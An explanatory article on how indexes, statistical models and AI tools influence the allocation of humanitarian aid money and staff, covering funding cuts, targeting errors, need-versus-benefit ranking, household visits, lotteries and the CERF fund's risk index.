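# Automated decision tools in humanitarian aid: how models steer money and staff, and who checks them

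## How aid money and staff are allocated, and where models come in

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter, medical care and protection that governments and charities provide to people caught in wars, disasters and epidemics. There is rarely enough of it, so officials and aid workers have to choose which countries, districts and families get it. They have long based these choices on field reports, negotiation and experience. Many now also use allocation tools, which are any indexes, formulas, statistical models or AI systems whose output influences where aid money, supplies or staff go. Some are spreadsheets that a careful reader could check in an afternoon, while others use satellite images or the phone records of a whole country. When a tool is wrong, a family may go without food, and it is often unclear who could have noticed the mistake and who is responsible for it.

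### Who decides

Most aid money comes from governments. A government can give it to a UN agency or a charity, or pay it into a pooled fund, which combines several donors' money under one manager. Multilateral organisations (chiefly UN agencies) received half of all direct donor funding in 2025, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary of an annual study of aid finance.

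The UN agencies divide the work roughly by subject. The World Food Programme (WFP) handles food, UNHCR handles refugees and UNICEF handles children. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates them and publishes a yearly appeal, the Global Humanitarian Overview, which sets out what the UN and its partners want to do and what it would cost. Donors choose which parts of the appeal to pay for.

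International charities such as the International Rescue Committee (IRC) and the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) run clinics and hand out cash, sometimes with a UN agency's money. Local organisations often make the final delivery of aid. According to OCHA's *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, local and national partners account for a record 55% of the money that pooled funds for single countries had allocated by the end of 2025. They also sit on more than 93% of the teams that lead the response in each country, though they still doubt whether anyone acts on their views.

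The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the one pooled fund that covers the whole world. CERF (2025) reported 144 donors and nearly $10 billion in allocations since 2006. It directly supports only UN agencies, which in turn work with partners. UN-managed pooled funds are becoming more important because the United States sent a large part of its 2026 aid through them. This worries some of the organisations that receive the money. In ICVA's *ALNAP launch event sessions of the Global Humanitarian Assistance (GHA) 2026 Report* (2026), Anita Kattakhuzy, policy director of the NEAR Network, warns that OCHA is turning from a coordinator into a gatekeeper for government money. An error in a fund manager's allocation method affects more aid when that manager controls more of the money.

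The delivery of a sack of grain may therefore depend on decisions in four or five organisations. The donor may never see the formula that produced the list of families who receive it.

### Four allocation decisions

At the highest level, donors and fund managers divide money between crises. In 2025 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) gave ten countries $112 million through its funding window for underfunded emergencies. Its staff consult an index of countries' risk and vulnerability when choosing which countries to fund.

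Some aid is paid out before a disaster strikes, because droughts, floods and storms often give warning and a fund can agree in advance to pay on a forecast. In April 2025, when forecasts pointed to a worsening drought in Afghanistan, CERF disbursed $6.75 million and the pooled Afghanistan Humanitarian Fund another $10 million, under a plan the two had developed together.

Inside a country, agencies have to choose which areas and households to help. Aid workers call this targeting. Agencies may pick districts first, then villages, and then use a committee or a formula to select families.

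Aid organisations also have to decide which clinic gets the nurse, which warehouse holds the vaccines and which road the truck takes. A UN initiative called Disha offers help with these choices by analysing anonymised phone data to find where people are fleeing, and satellite images to find damaged buildings. Its product lead told the news agency AFP that the aim was to let responders "avoid going to the wrong place" (Geo News, *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, 2026).

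Errors at higher levels of allocation limit what decisions at lower levels can achieve. For example, an accurate list of the poorest families in a district does not help them if the district received no money.

### The kinds of tool

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score by weighting and adding them. Suppose country A scores 8 out of 10 for conflict and 4 for hunger, while country B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, 6.5 to 6. If conflict counts for three quarters of the score, A scores higher, 7 to 5.75. The ranking changes even though the facts in both countries stay the same, so whoever sets the weights is judging what matters, whether or not they see it that way.

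A regression also attaches weights to traits, but a statistician estimates the weights from data. For example, surveyors might measure what 2,000 households spend and record easily observed traits such as family size, roofing material and livestock. The statistician then works out how well these traits predict spending, and the agency uses the resulting formula to estimate the poverty of families whose spending nobody has measured. In aid work, this formula is called a proxy means test. Its estimates can be no better than the survey data, which go out of date quickly in a war.

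A trigger is a threshold that the parties agree on in advance. They release money when a forecast or measurement crosses it. The threshold can be as simple as one river level at one gauge. The trigger works because of the rest of the arrangement, most importantly a sum already committed and a plan for spending it.

Machine-learning rankings order places or people by predicted need. The algorithm searches for patterns across many variables, such as prices, rainfall, night-time lights or phone use, without the analyst having to specify in advance how they combine. Such a ranking may predict better than a regression, but staff usually find it harder to work out why one village ranked above another.

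Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are used in allocation for paperwork. They can summarise needs assessments, draft funding proposals or score proposals against a fund's criteria. A model that only edits a report's prose barely affects who gets aid. But if a model scores forty proposals and the committee reads only the top ten, the scores have ruled out the other thirty.

### Advice, ranking by default and automatic release

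The same model can have much more or less influence depending on how people use its output. In advisory use, staff read the output alongside field reports and other evidence, and a named person decides. In default ranking, the order the tool produces stands unless someone changes it. For example, a list of families goes to the distribution point as produced unless the village committee strikes a name. In automatic release, money goes out when a reading exceeds a set threshold, without a fresh decision.

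This determines when anyone can catch an error. When a model only advises, staff can find its mistakes by comparing its output with other evidence, if they have time. When its ranking is the default, nobody is obliged to check it. When money is released automatically, people have to check either before the event, when they write the rule, or after the money has gone. CERF reports that in Bangladesh in 2024 it released funds 16 minutes after flood warnings, which let partners reach communities five days before the peak, while the roads were still open. The process was designed for speed, and it left almost no time for anyone to reconsider.

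A tool's label is a poor guide to how much it influences decisions. An advisory tool's ranking becomes the default when the people who should weigh its advice are too few or too busy to disagree with it.

### Exclusion and inclusion error

Two measures describe how well a tool or committee selects recipients. Exclusion error is the share of people qualifying for aid under the stated rule who are left out. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who do not qualify under that rule.

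Suppose a programme has 3,000 places in a district with 3,000 eligible households, and 1,650 of those places go to eligible households. The other 1,350 go to households that do not qualify, and 1,350 eligible households get nothing. Exclusion error is 1,350 out of 3,000 eligible households, or 45%. Inclusion error is 1,350 out of 3,000 recipients, also 45%.

The two figures match because the programme has as many places as there are eligible households. If E is the number of eligible households, P is the number of places (all of them filled) and C is the number of places that go to eligible households, then exclusion error is 1 − C/E and inclusion error is 1 − C/P. Unless C is zero, the two errors are equal only when E equals P. The table shows what happens when a budget cut halves the places while the number of eligible households stays at 3,000.

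| Places | Places that go to eligible households | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,650 | 45% | 45% |
| 1,500 | 825 | 72.5% | 45% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 (perfect selection) | 50% | 0% |

In the middle row, the tool selects as accurately as before, with 55% of places still going to eligible households, but exclusion error is much higher. In the last row, it makes no mistakes, yet half the eligible households still go without. Exclusion error therefore reflects both bad selection and a shortage of places, and readers cannot separate the two without knowing the number of places.

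Both measures also depend on the stated rule. If an agency tightens the rule so that only 1,500 households qualify, the perfect tool's exclusion error drops from 50% to zero, even though no additional family receives aid.

Auditors can check for wrongly included families by visiting those on the list. Families that the tool wrongly passed over are harder to find because they may not appear in any record.

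### Less money, fewer staff and thinner data

Aid organisations are adopting these tools during the sharpest contraction in the sector's history. Total humanitarian funding fell from a record $47.5 billion in 2022 to an estimated $33.3 billion in 2025, according to *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026), a Bosnian news report by Federalna on a study by the aid-evaluation network ALNAP. Knowledge4Policy puts the drop in 2025 alone at 20% and attributes nearly nine-tenths of it to the United States and Germany.

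The UN and its partners responded by narrowing their appeals to the people with the most severe needs, a practice they call hyper-prioritisation. NRC (2025) dates a hyper-prioritised appeal to June 2025. The overview for 2026 continued this approach, with 239 million people listed as in need, 135 million targeted for help and 87 million given immediate priority. The full plan would cost $33 billion, and the most urgent part $23 billion. ICVA's account of the funding report's launch puts the number of people excluded from vital assistance at 152 million, which is the difference between 239 million and 87 million.

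Reports differ on how much of the 2026 appeal was funded. On 7 December 2026, Al-Monitor's *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026), a Reuters story, put it at about 71%, while Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) put it at 45%. Part of the gap may come from using different totals, since 45% of $33 billion is about 65% of the $23 billion core. The figures for people reached are less disputed. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that aid reached 95 million people in 2026 and that 31 million with severe needs received none. The new appeal is somewhat wider, at $37 billion for 148 million people, but according to OCHA's analysis, a growing share of the response is going to the most severe cases.

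Sorting people by severity on this scale takes data and a method of ranking, so models look attractive. Critics object to the sorting itself. The charity Concern (2025) called hyper-prioritisation "a symptom of underfunding, not a solution to it". It also complained that the UN now lists fewer people as in need than a few years ago, although conditions have grown much worse. As in the district example, the rule for who counts as in need has been tightened, but here the change applies worldwide.

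Staff numbers are falling too. FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management* (2026) gives preliminary findings that the workforce across the whole UN system shrank by roughly 12% between 2024 and 2025, with cuts falling unevenly across organisations and types of contract. For the humanitarian sector, Federalna cites an estimate that up to 23% of jobs were lost in 2025. A manager with fewer analysts has more reason to want a tool that ranks districts overnight, but also has fewer people to check its rankings.

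Humanitarian data are also getting worse. Heilprin (2026), in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data*, reported that monitoring systems, assessments and institutional records were at risk just as organisations struggled to identify those most in need. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that fewer countries had data that met the technical requirements of the main annual count of hungry people than at any time in a decade. Eighteen countries and territories lacked comparable data for 2025. These included Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, which together had more than 27 million people in urgent need of food aid in 2024. The global total fell partly because it left these people out. A tool that used such totals without accounting for the missing data would move money away from the places where data collection has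 collapsed.

### Two organisations that use them

WFP adopted an AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 to "optimize resources and accelerate frontline response", and describes it as the first of its kind in the UN (WFP, 2025). WFP's best-known tool is HungerMap Live, a public platform that combines data on food, climate, prices and conflict. WFP launched it in 2020 to monitor more than 90 countries, using AI to estimate hunger where data were missing, and added forecasting in April 2026.

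In Somalia, about 6 million people face crisis levels of hunger, and WFP can reach about one in ten of those in need. allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026) reports that WFP staff used HungerMap to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres from Mogadishu, and then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. "We knew it prior," said Simon Renk, who heads WFP's vulnerability analysis in Somalia. The platform helps staff decide which communities to help first and whether to send cash or specialised nutrition, but it does not replace assessment on the ground.

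This is WFP's own account of one success. It gives no count of districts that the tool missed or wrongly flagged, and no comparison with what field staff would have found without it. Malnourished children were still filling Burhakaba's medical centres, so the warning did not prevent the emergency, though it may have made it smaller. Renk said better ranking "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

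The IRC has a broader range of AI projects. In November 2026 it counted 20, many of which have little to do with allocation. Annan (2026), the organisation's head of research and innovation, described several of them in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*. One that is relevant to allocation uses satellite images to find children missing from census records and adapts vaccine delivery routes as conflict and weather change. Annan expects it to find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%, but the pilots in Somalia had not yet begun when she wrote in October.

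There are firmer numbers for an IRC assistant that drafts answers to displaced people's questions. Over six months in four countries, moderators and protection officers scored its answers for safety and sensitivity to the client, and the pass rate rose from 52% to 77%. Because roughly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person review every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. Human review can work for an information service because moderators can often recognize a bad answer by reading it. A ranked list of villages is much harder to check, because it doesn't show which villages were wrongly left out.

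### Who can object

People who depend on aid can seldom go elsewhere when they are treated badly, as a shop's customers can, or vote against those who misdirect spending, as citizens can. There may be only one food distribution within walking distance, and the officials who chose the formula answer to donors in other countries. Suing is even harder, because the UN has broad immunity in national courts and displaced families rarely have a lawyer. Annan, an advocate of the technology, acknowledges that no one is less able than people in crisis to refuse a tool, dispute its mistakes or stop using it.

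CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 200 organisations verified against a common standard for aid work, likewise treats accountability to affected people as "fundamentally a question of power". Allocation tools add a practical difficulty, because a family can't contest a decision without knowing that someone made one, and a household missing from a list may not know that a formula or a person scored it. The neighbours and local aid workers who could see the mistake usually had no part in setting the formula's weights.

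## Deciding whether to use a model, and what it should aim for

An agency considering an allocation tool first has to work out whether it lacks resources, such as money, nurses or trucks, or knowledge of who and where the neediest people are. A model can supply only the knowledge. In Burhakaba, WFP's analysts already knew about the hunger that the agency's map flagged, but they lacked food. Vaccinators looking for children whom the census missed do need that knowledge, because even with enough vaccine they have to know where to go.

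The agency also has to define success. "Help the most vulnerable" is too vague for an analyst, who needs a quantity to predict, such as how much a household will consume over the coming year or how much a transfer would raise its consumption. The two quantities produce different lists of families. If managers don't choose between them, the analyst will, perhaps based on whatever the last survey measured.

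### What a model has to beat

Suppose a district has 7,500 households, and 3,000 of them qualify for help under the stated rule. A budget cut has left the agency with 1,500 transfers of $100, so even a perfect model would exclude half of those who qualify. A model whose picks are right 60% of the time would reach 900 qualifying households and exclude the other 70%. Whether that is a good result depends on what the agency would have done without the model. The accuracy figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any programme.

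| Method | Eligible households reached | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 1,500 | 50% | 0% |
| Model, 60% right | 900 | 70% | 40% |
| Simple rule, 52% right | 780 | 74% | 48% |
| Lottery among all households | 600 | 80% | 60% |
| Equal shares of $20 each | 3,000 | 0% | 60% |

With 1,500 transfers, the model gets aid to 300 more eligible households than a lottery would, but only 120 more than the simple rule. If the model costs $20,000 to build and run, the agency can afford 1,300 transfers instead of 1,500. At 60% accuracy, 780 of those go to eligible households, the same number the simple rule would reach with 1,500 transfers.

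A simple rule might be "every household with a child under two and no adult in work". Neighbours can check it, and a family can tell whether someone has applied it wrongly. Such a rule can also perform surprisingly well. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, used German labour-market records to see which data help to identify jobseekers who will stay out of work for a year or more. They sorted the data into five groups and found that most of the gain came from people's past dealings with the employment agency. A rule based on past unemployment alone captured nearly all the useful information. Few aid agencies have records as good as Germany's, so their best variable may do less well. They can still run the same comparison before paying for anything more elaborate.

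Equal shares leave nobody out, which makes them attractive where nearly everyone needs help. In this district, though, three-fifths of the money would go to households that don't qualify, and $20 may be too little to help those that do. Some aid, such as a vaccine dose or a nurse's post, also can't be divided into equal shares.

Villagers can also choose the recipients themselves. A village committee may know things that no survey records, such as whose son has stopped sending money home, but its members may also favour their own relatives. The accuracy of this method varies too much from place to place to summarise in a single row of the table.

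### Ranking by need and ranking by benefit

Suppose a widow lives alone on $1.00 a day, and a transfer would raise that to $1.30. A farmer who also lives alone, with land but no money for seed, gets by on $1.50, and the same transfer would raise that to $2.10. Ranking by need puts the widow first, while ranking by benefit puts the farmer first because the farmer's gain is twice as large.

Economists combine the two aims with a function, W, that assigns a value to a household's consumption. An extra dollar adds less value when the household is better off. If Y is consumption without aid and Δ is the gain from aid, then helping a household adds W(Y + Δ) − W(Y), and the planner picks the recipients who maximize the total. If W is a logarithm, only percentage gains matter, so the farmer, who gains 40%, comes before the widow, who gains 30%. The function W(Y) = −1/(2Y²) gives more weight to the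 poor. Under it, helping the widow adds about 0.20 and helping the farmer adds about 0.11, so the widow comes first.

The best-known evidence on how often the two rankings disagree comes from rural Kenya. According to the project summary, *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, the charity GiveDirectly made one-off transfers of about $1,000 there in an experiment across 653 villages. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, analysed 4,749 eligible households. They used the sort of traits in a proxy means test to predict how much each household would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They compared the most deprived half of the households with the half that stood to gain most.

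Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the most deprived half of households than in the half that stood to gain most, but the transfer's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that stood to gain most. Large households and households headed by middle-aged people tended to gain more, while households headed by the young or the old were more often deprived. Households that had recently applied for a loan also gained more, which suggests that some of them had a use for capital but couldn't borrow it. In its published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) concludes that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

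The exception is food security, the outcome closest to emergency work. The more deprived households appeared to gain more on a food security index. Haushofer and colleagues distrust this result because every household received the same sum, so gains per person were bound to look small in large families. When the researchers looked at total food consumption instead, the trade-off returned.

An emergency agency should be careful about applying the study's main conclusion. The study covers one programme, in which every household had already passed a poverty test, so even the "less deprived" half was poor. Unlike a month's flour, a $1,000 transfer can start a small business. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sits on its board, though the team registered its analysis in advance. Haushofer and colleagues also cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no such trade-off, and one in Malawi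 in which village chiefs, without a model, tended to give farm supplies to households that could get more out of them.

Predicting benefit at all is the harder problem, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without aid. Analysts have to compare households that received aid with similar ones that didn't, ideally in a randomised trial. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five such trials, ranging from grants for very poor families in India to small school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people with worse prospects benefited more on average, but individual gains varied widely around that average. To imitate very good estimates, Sharma and Wilder gave their model partial information about the outcomes in advance. Ranking by benefit then clearly beat ranking by need, even when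 they biased the estimates or gave extra weight to the worst-off. But with the data actually available in most of the trials, the estimates were too poor to rely on.

The method of estimation matters too. In the Kenyan data, ordinary regression greatly overestimated the gains of the people it picked as likely to benefit. An agency with no trial data of its own would be guessing, and its mistakes would be very hard to catch, because a visitor can confirm that a family is poor but not how much a transfer it never received would have helped. For most emergencies, then, need is safer to predict than benefit, and it is also the basis for aid that the humanitarian principle of impartiality requires.

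### Better predictions, more places or more visits

Suppose that, in the district with 1,500 places, 70% of the model's top 1,000 picks qualify, but only 40% of the last 500 do, as do 40% of the households just below the cutoff. The 1,500 places would still reach 900 eligible households, and the agency wants to reach 150 more.

The agency could improve the model until 70% of all its picks were right. It could instead pay for more places, but these would go to households further down the list, so it would need 375 of them, at a cost of $37,500. Or it could send staff to households around the cutoff and give transfers only to those that turn out to qualify. Suppose staff visit 625 households, find 250 that qualify and give them half of the last 500 places. The other 250 places go out unchecked and reach 100 eligible households. The last 500 places then reach 350 eligible households instead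 of 200. If each visit costs $40, this costs $25,000, so the better model is worth buying only if the improvement costs less than that per round.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues turn this sort of comparison into a general method. They define an allocation problem by the data available about people, the number of places, and a function that scores the results. For each combination, they calculate the best total score that any selection rule could achieve, so they can see how much the score rises with a little more data or a few more places. If the last dollar spent on places does more good than the last dollar spent on data, the agency should move money from data to places until the last dollar does as much good on either.

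They tested this in a simulation based on a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. An interview cost $13 and a transfer $100, both adjusted for local prices. The simulated agency began with data on 20% of households and aid places for 5%. Measured by the number of poor households reached, adding places did far more good than expanding data by the same amount. But it also cost about eight times as much, which offset the greater benefit, so the starting mix was already efficient.

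They then switched the score to the second function in the example of the widow and the farmer, which gives more credit for reaching the very poorest. With the same families and prices, the agency now did better by spending much of its initial budget on interviews. In a further simulation, with data fixed at 20%, a small budget did the most good when it went to a few people in large transfers, and a larger budget when it went to many people in smaller transfers. This abrupt switch disappeared when the amount of data could also vary.

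The method assumes that the agency knows its goal, its costs and what each option would achieve. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues acknowledge that organisations don't always record what prediction costs them. More seriously, the advice can depend on a function that few aid managers have ever seen. Whoever picks this function decides how much more a dollar is worth to a destitute family than to a poor one, and nobody outside the office is likely to notice. An agency can partly protect itself by running the calculation with several functions and acting with confidence only where the results match.

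### Visiting the borderline cases

Better data can't remove all error. Two households may match on every trait in the survey even though one has savings and the other has debts. Statisticians use the term "aleatoric uncertainty" for what remains uncertain after the best possible prediction. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) worked out how best to use a limited number of visits, assuming that a model gives the correct probability that each household qualifies and that a visit reveals whether it does.

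They divide the ranked list into three bands. Households at the top receive aid without a visit because they very probably qualify. Households at the bottom receive neither aid nor a visit, because a visitor would rarely find one that qualifies. Staff visit households in the middle band, which spans the cutoff that would apply if the model were used alone.

The border between the top and middle bands depends only on prices, provided the budget covers everyone above it. If a visit costs c and a transfer costs t, the border is at a probability of 1 − c/t. In the district, a visit costs $40 and a transfer costs $100, so the border is at 1 − 40/100, or 60%. Giving a transfer without a visit to a household with a 60% chance of qualifying wastes $40 on average, which is the price of a visit. Households with a 70% chance should therefore get the money directly, and those with a 40% chance should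 get a visit first. If visits cost as much as transfers, the agency shouldn't make any visits.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the rule on landmine records from Granada, a municipality in Colombia where about 10% of the land units were contaminated. When clearance teams could cover 10% of the units, the best model alone identified 39% of the contaminated ones. Inspecting another 10% of units, chosen by the rule, raised this to 70%. Choosing the inspections at random raised a simpler model's result only from 35% to 39%. On US census data, the same approach increased the share of correct picks for a hypothetical low-income programme from 65% to 80%.

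These calculations used past records and assumed that every inspection gave the right answer, but a real visitor can misjudge a family or take a bribe. They also assumed that the model's probabilities were correct, which is an even weaker assumption. If a model wrongly gives displaced families a low score, they fall into the bottom band, where nobody visits, and the system will appear to be working well in the agency's own records. Reserving some visits for households picked at random from the bottom of the list would make the system slightly less efficient, but it would give staff a chance of finding this kind of error.

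### Leaving some places to chance

Visiting households takes time and requires safe roads. An agency that can't make these visits may have hundreds of households with almost the same score and no sound basis for choosing among them. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that the agency should then draw lots.

In the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, a person has a claim to something when others owe it to her as a matter of fairness. A stronger claim should bring a better chance of getting it, but people with weaker claims should still have some chance. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, for the sake of two percentage points. Broome proposes a lottery weighted by the strength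 of each claim.

Jain and colleagues add that the scores are uncertain, so a strict ranking treats noise as real information. They also worry that the same people will be turned away repeatedly. If three agencies use the same ranking and the same cutoff, a family just below the cutoff gets nothing from any of them. If each agency instead gave that family an independent 50% chance, the family would get nothing only one time in eight.

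The usual reply comes from another philosopher, Brad Hooker. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, a weighted lottery will sometimes give the medicine to the second, which seems plainly unfair. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery. With 1,500 places, the agency might give 750 to the households at the top of the list and allocate the other 750 by lottery among the next 1,500, with better odds for higher scores.

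On Swiss unemployment records, the partial lottery identified people who would stay out of work almost as well as selecting by predicted risk alone. Among the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% stayed out of work for at least a year. Using the partial lottery instead lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points. A small drop is to be expected, since the lottery affects only people whom the model could barely tell apart.

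A lottery can still lower the expected result, and Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that it can't raise it if the decision-maker knows all the relevant probabilities. A lottery's expected result is an average over the possible selections, so it can't exceed that of the best one. An agency that trusts its probabilities therefore needs a reason other than efficiency for drawing lots, such as Broome's.

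The case changes if the agency has only a rough range for each household's need. Suppose the ranges for households A and B overlap and there is one place. Always picking A may mean passing over the needier household every time, whereas a coin toss gives the needier household a 50% chance, whichever one it is. Goldberg and colleagues show that randomising is the best protection against such a worst case. They also warn against giving everyone above a threshold the same chance in the draw, because a clearly weaker candidate can then beat a clearly stronger one.

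Research funders have run partial lotteries since 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council began. A scientist who loses a draw can usually apply again the next year, but a hungry family may not be able to wait that long. Lotteries also create comparable groups of winners and losers, as Goldberg and colleagues note for research grants. An agency would need data from such groups to find out who benefits most from its aid.

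### The case for using models in aid, and two objections

Annan, of the IRC, argues for adoption because the shortage is so large. She says organisations that could reach more people for less money need to learn how. Her best evidence is that staff at the IRC's information service reported working about 70% faster with an AI assistant, but answering questions is a different task from deciding who gets vaccinated. The gains she gives for the tool meant to find missing children are forecasts. Her argument supports running trials, but not yet relying on a model to allocate aid.

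Mukesh Kapila, a former UN humanitarian coordinator in Sudan, thinks the sector is applying AI to the wrong problems. In *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid* (2026), he writes that algorithms don't make food or filter water. He guesses that about 40% of humanitarian effort is office work and applies the roughly 25% efficiency gain that researchers have found in some industries. That would save a tenth of human effort, which he considers too little to make up for the cuts.

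Both inputs to Kapila's estimate are rough, and it counts only saved labour. It leaves out gains like the one in the district example, where using the model produced no extra food and saved no staff time, but got the same transfers to 900 eligible households instead of the 600 a lottery would have reached. He is right that this gain is limited, since even perfect selection would leave 1,500 eligible households with nothing. He also makes an exception for acting ahead of disasters, where he thinks the benefits of AI are strongest.

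Kapila also doubts that anyone can code the choice of whom to save, and he fears that a model trained on past data will learn that forgotten crises matter less because donors forgot them. Whether it does depends on what the analyst trains it to predict. A model that predicts funding will reproduce past neglect, but one that predicts hunger need not, as long as somebody measured hunger in the forgotten places. The Ethiopian simulation partly supports his doubt about coding the choice, because its advice changed with a value judgement that no data could settle. But a committee without a formula makes the same judgement, and it may never write it down. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes to learn such judgements from people in many cultures, though he has so far validated his model only on synthetic people.

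Vinck and Pham (2026) argue in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that the fundamental risks lie in who has authority over data and decisions and who can correct mistakes, and that better accuracy would not remove these risks. They say no AI system should determine access to aid unless affected people can appeal and someone in a named role has the power to reverse the result. They also want local organisations to have a real say in choosing the model and deciding how much risk to accept, because consultation means little if a foreign headquarters still makes those decisions.

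Their evidence is thin. It includes one cash programme in north-east Nigeria, where digital assistance deepened exclusion, but they don't compare it with a similar programme run on paper. Village committees and paper lists can be just as hard to challenge. Still, an agency can test their condition before launch by asking who would hear a complaint and what that person could change.

In the district example, the model leaves out 2,100 eligible households. With only 1,500 full transfers to give, any method would leave out at least 1,500 eligible households. The other 600 miss out because their transfers went to households that don't qualify. Appeals could therefore help at most 600 households, and only if the agency keeps some transfers in reserve for those that win.

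## Dividing emergency funds between countries

Funds that choose between whole countries face the same kind of shortage as the agency in the district example, but a single decision can move tens of millions of dollars. This section uses CERF, the UN's global emergency fund, as its example because OCHA, which runs it, has published much of its method. On 2 October 2026 the fund released $160 million for neglected crises. OCHA's press release, which allAfrica carried as *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026), described the money as part of a push to reach the 87 million people in most severe need. The release amounts to less than $2 for each of them. Xinhua's *UN allocates 160 mln USD for humanitarian aid in 12 humanitarian countries* (2026) reports that $150 million was for 12 countries and territories, including Sudan, Yemen and Cuba, and $10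 million was for people with disabilities in the same places.

CERF has two main funding windows. Rapid response pays for new emergencies and those that suddenly worsen, and normally takes about two-thirds of the money. The rest goes to underfunded emergencies, usually in two rounds a year. Staff use an index and a formula for the underfunded rounds, and a regression to help set the size of rapid response grants.

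### How the fund chooses neglected crises

The Emergency Relief Coordinator, currently Tom Fletcher, heads OCHA, makes CERF's final decisions and sets the total for each underfunded round. In a paper on CERF's decision-making that it updated in October 2025, OCHA describes the underfunded window as the main way to correct the fund's budget mid-year, by tens of millions of dollars if necessary. A bad season for floods and cyclones can therefore leave less aid for people caught in a long war on another continent.

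CERF's staff then score every country for need, work out how well donors have funded each response, read the response plans and consult other organisations. Eight UN agencies, including WFP, UNICEF and UNHCR, sit on a working group and name the emergencies they would fund, with reasons. Since CERF directly funds only UN agencies, most members of the group are advising on grants they could receive. OCHA's *CERF Underfunded Emergencies Methodology Note* (2025) lists the Red Cross's disaster fund and a network of charities among the others that staff consult.

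Staff next sort the countries into tiers by how strong a candidate each is. OCHA's *CERF AG Background Paper on Prioritisation Decision Making*, the 2023 version of the same paper, describes four tiers. Staff look for a mix of large and small crises rather than simply funding the top tier, and they usually pass over countries that received money in the previous round, so that each grant can be larger. This doesn't keep a country out for long. Burkina Faso and Mali were on the October 2026 list, and both had shared in a $100 million allocation in December 2025, as allAfrica's *UN Calls for Stepped-Up Commitments to Global Emergency Fund* reports.

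The staff send the Coordinator a recommendation that explains why each country was chosen and proposes an amount. He can accept or change it. CERF then publishes the decision with a summary of the reasons, and the senior UN humanitarian official in each country leads the planning. This planning is slow for an emergency fund. For the second round of 2025, OCHA's *Allocation Strategy Development* (2025) gave country teams until 9 March 2026 to submit their plans.

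### The index and its weights

CERF's staff developed the CERF Index for Risk and Vulnerability in late 2015. The index has three components and gives every country a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for greater need and risk.

Two of the components come from INFORM, an open-source project hosted by the European Commission. INFORM Risk estimates the risk that a country will face a humanitarian crisis in the next three to five years, based on its hazards, the vulnerability of its people and its capacity to cope. INFORM Severity measures how bad existing crises are, based on how far they reach, what condition people are in and what makes the crises hard to resolve. CERF's staff build the third component, giving equal weight to early warnings, food insecurity and conflict.

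The index is (R + S + T)/3, where R, S and T are the three components, each on a scale of 0 to 100. For countries that have no INFORM Severity score, staff leave out S and use (R + T)/2. The table applies both versions to an invented country.

| Component | Score | Weight with a Severity score | Weight without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFORM Risk | 60 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| INFORM Severity | 90 | 1/3 | none |
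| CERF's own component | 60 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Index** | | **70** | **60** |

The country scores 70 if INFORM lists it and 60 if INFORM doesn't. A neighbour that scores 65 either way would rank below it in the first case and above it in the second, even though conditions in neither country have changed.

Missing data can also raise a score. Listing a country changes its score by a third of the gap between S and the average of R and T, upward if S is above that average and downward if it is below. Here S is 30 points above the average, so the country loses 10 points when its Severity score is missing. If its Severity score were 30 instead of 90, it would score 50 when listed and 60 when not.

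In late 2024 INFORM Severity covered 93 countries and INFORM Risk covered 191, so about half of all countries get the two-part version. Most of them probably have no large crisis to measure, so leaving out the severity component is reasonable. But a country with a serious crisis that nobody has assessed could be scored too low. CERF's staff could notice the gap when they read the country's documents or talk to agencies there, but they would have to know that the missing assessment was why the score was too low.

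### How much conflict counts

The published weights don't show how much a war affects a country's score. Conflict makes up a third of CERF's own component, which is a third of the index, so its direct weight is one-ninth. If the conflict part rises by 30 points, the index rises by about 3.3 points. For a country without a Severity score, the weight is one-sixth and the same rise adds 5 points.

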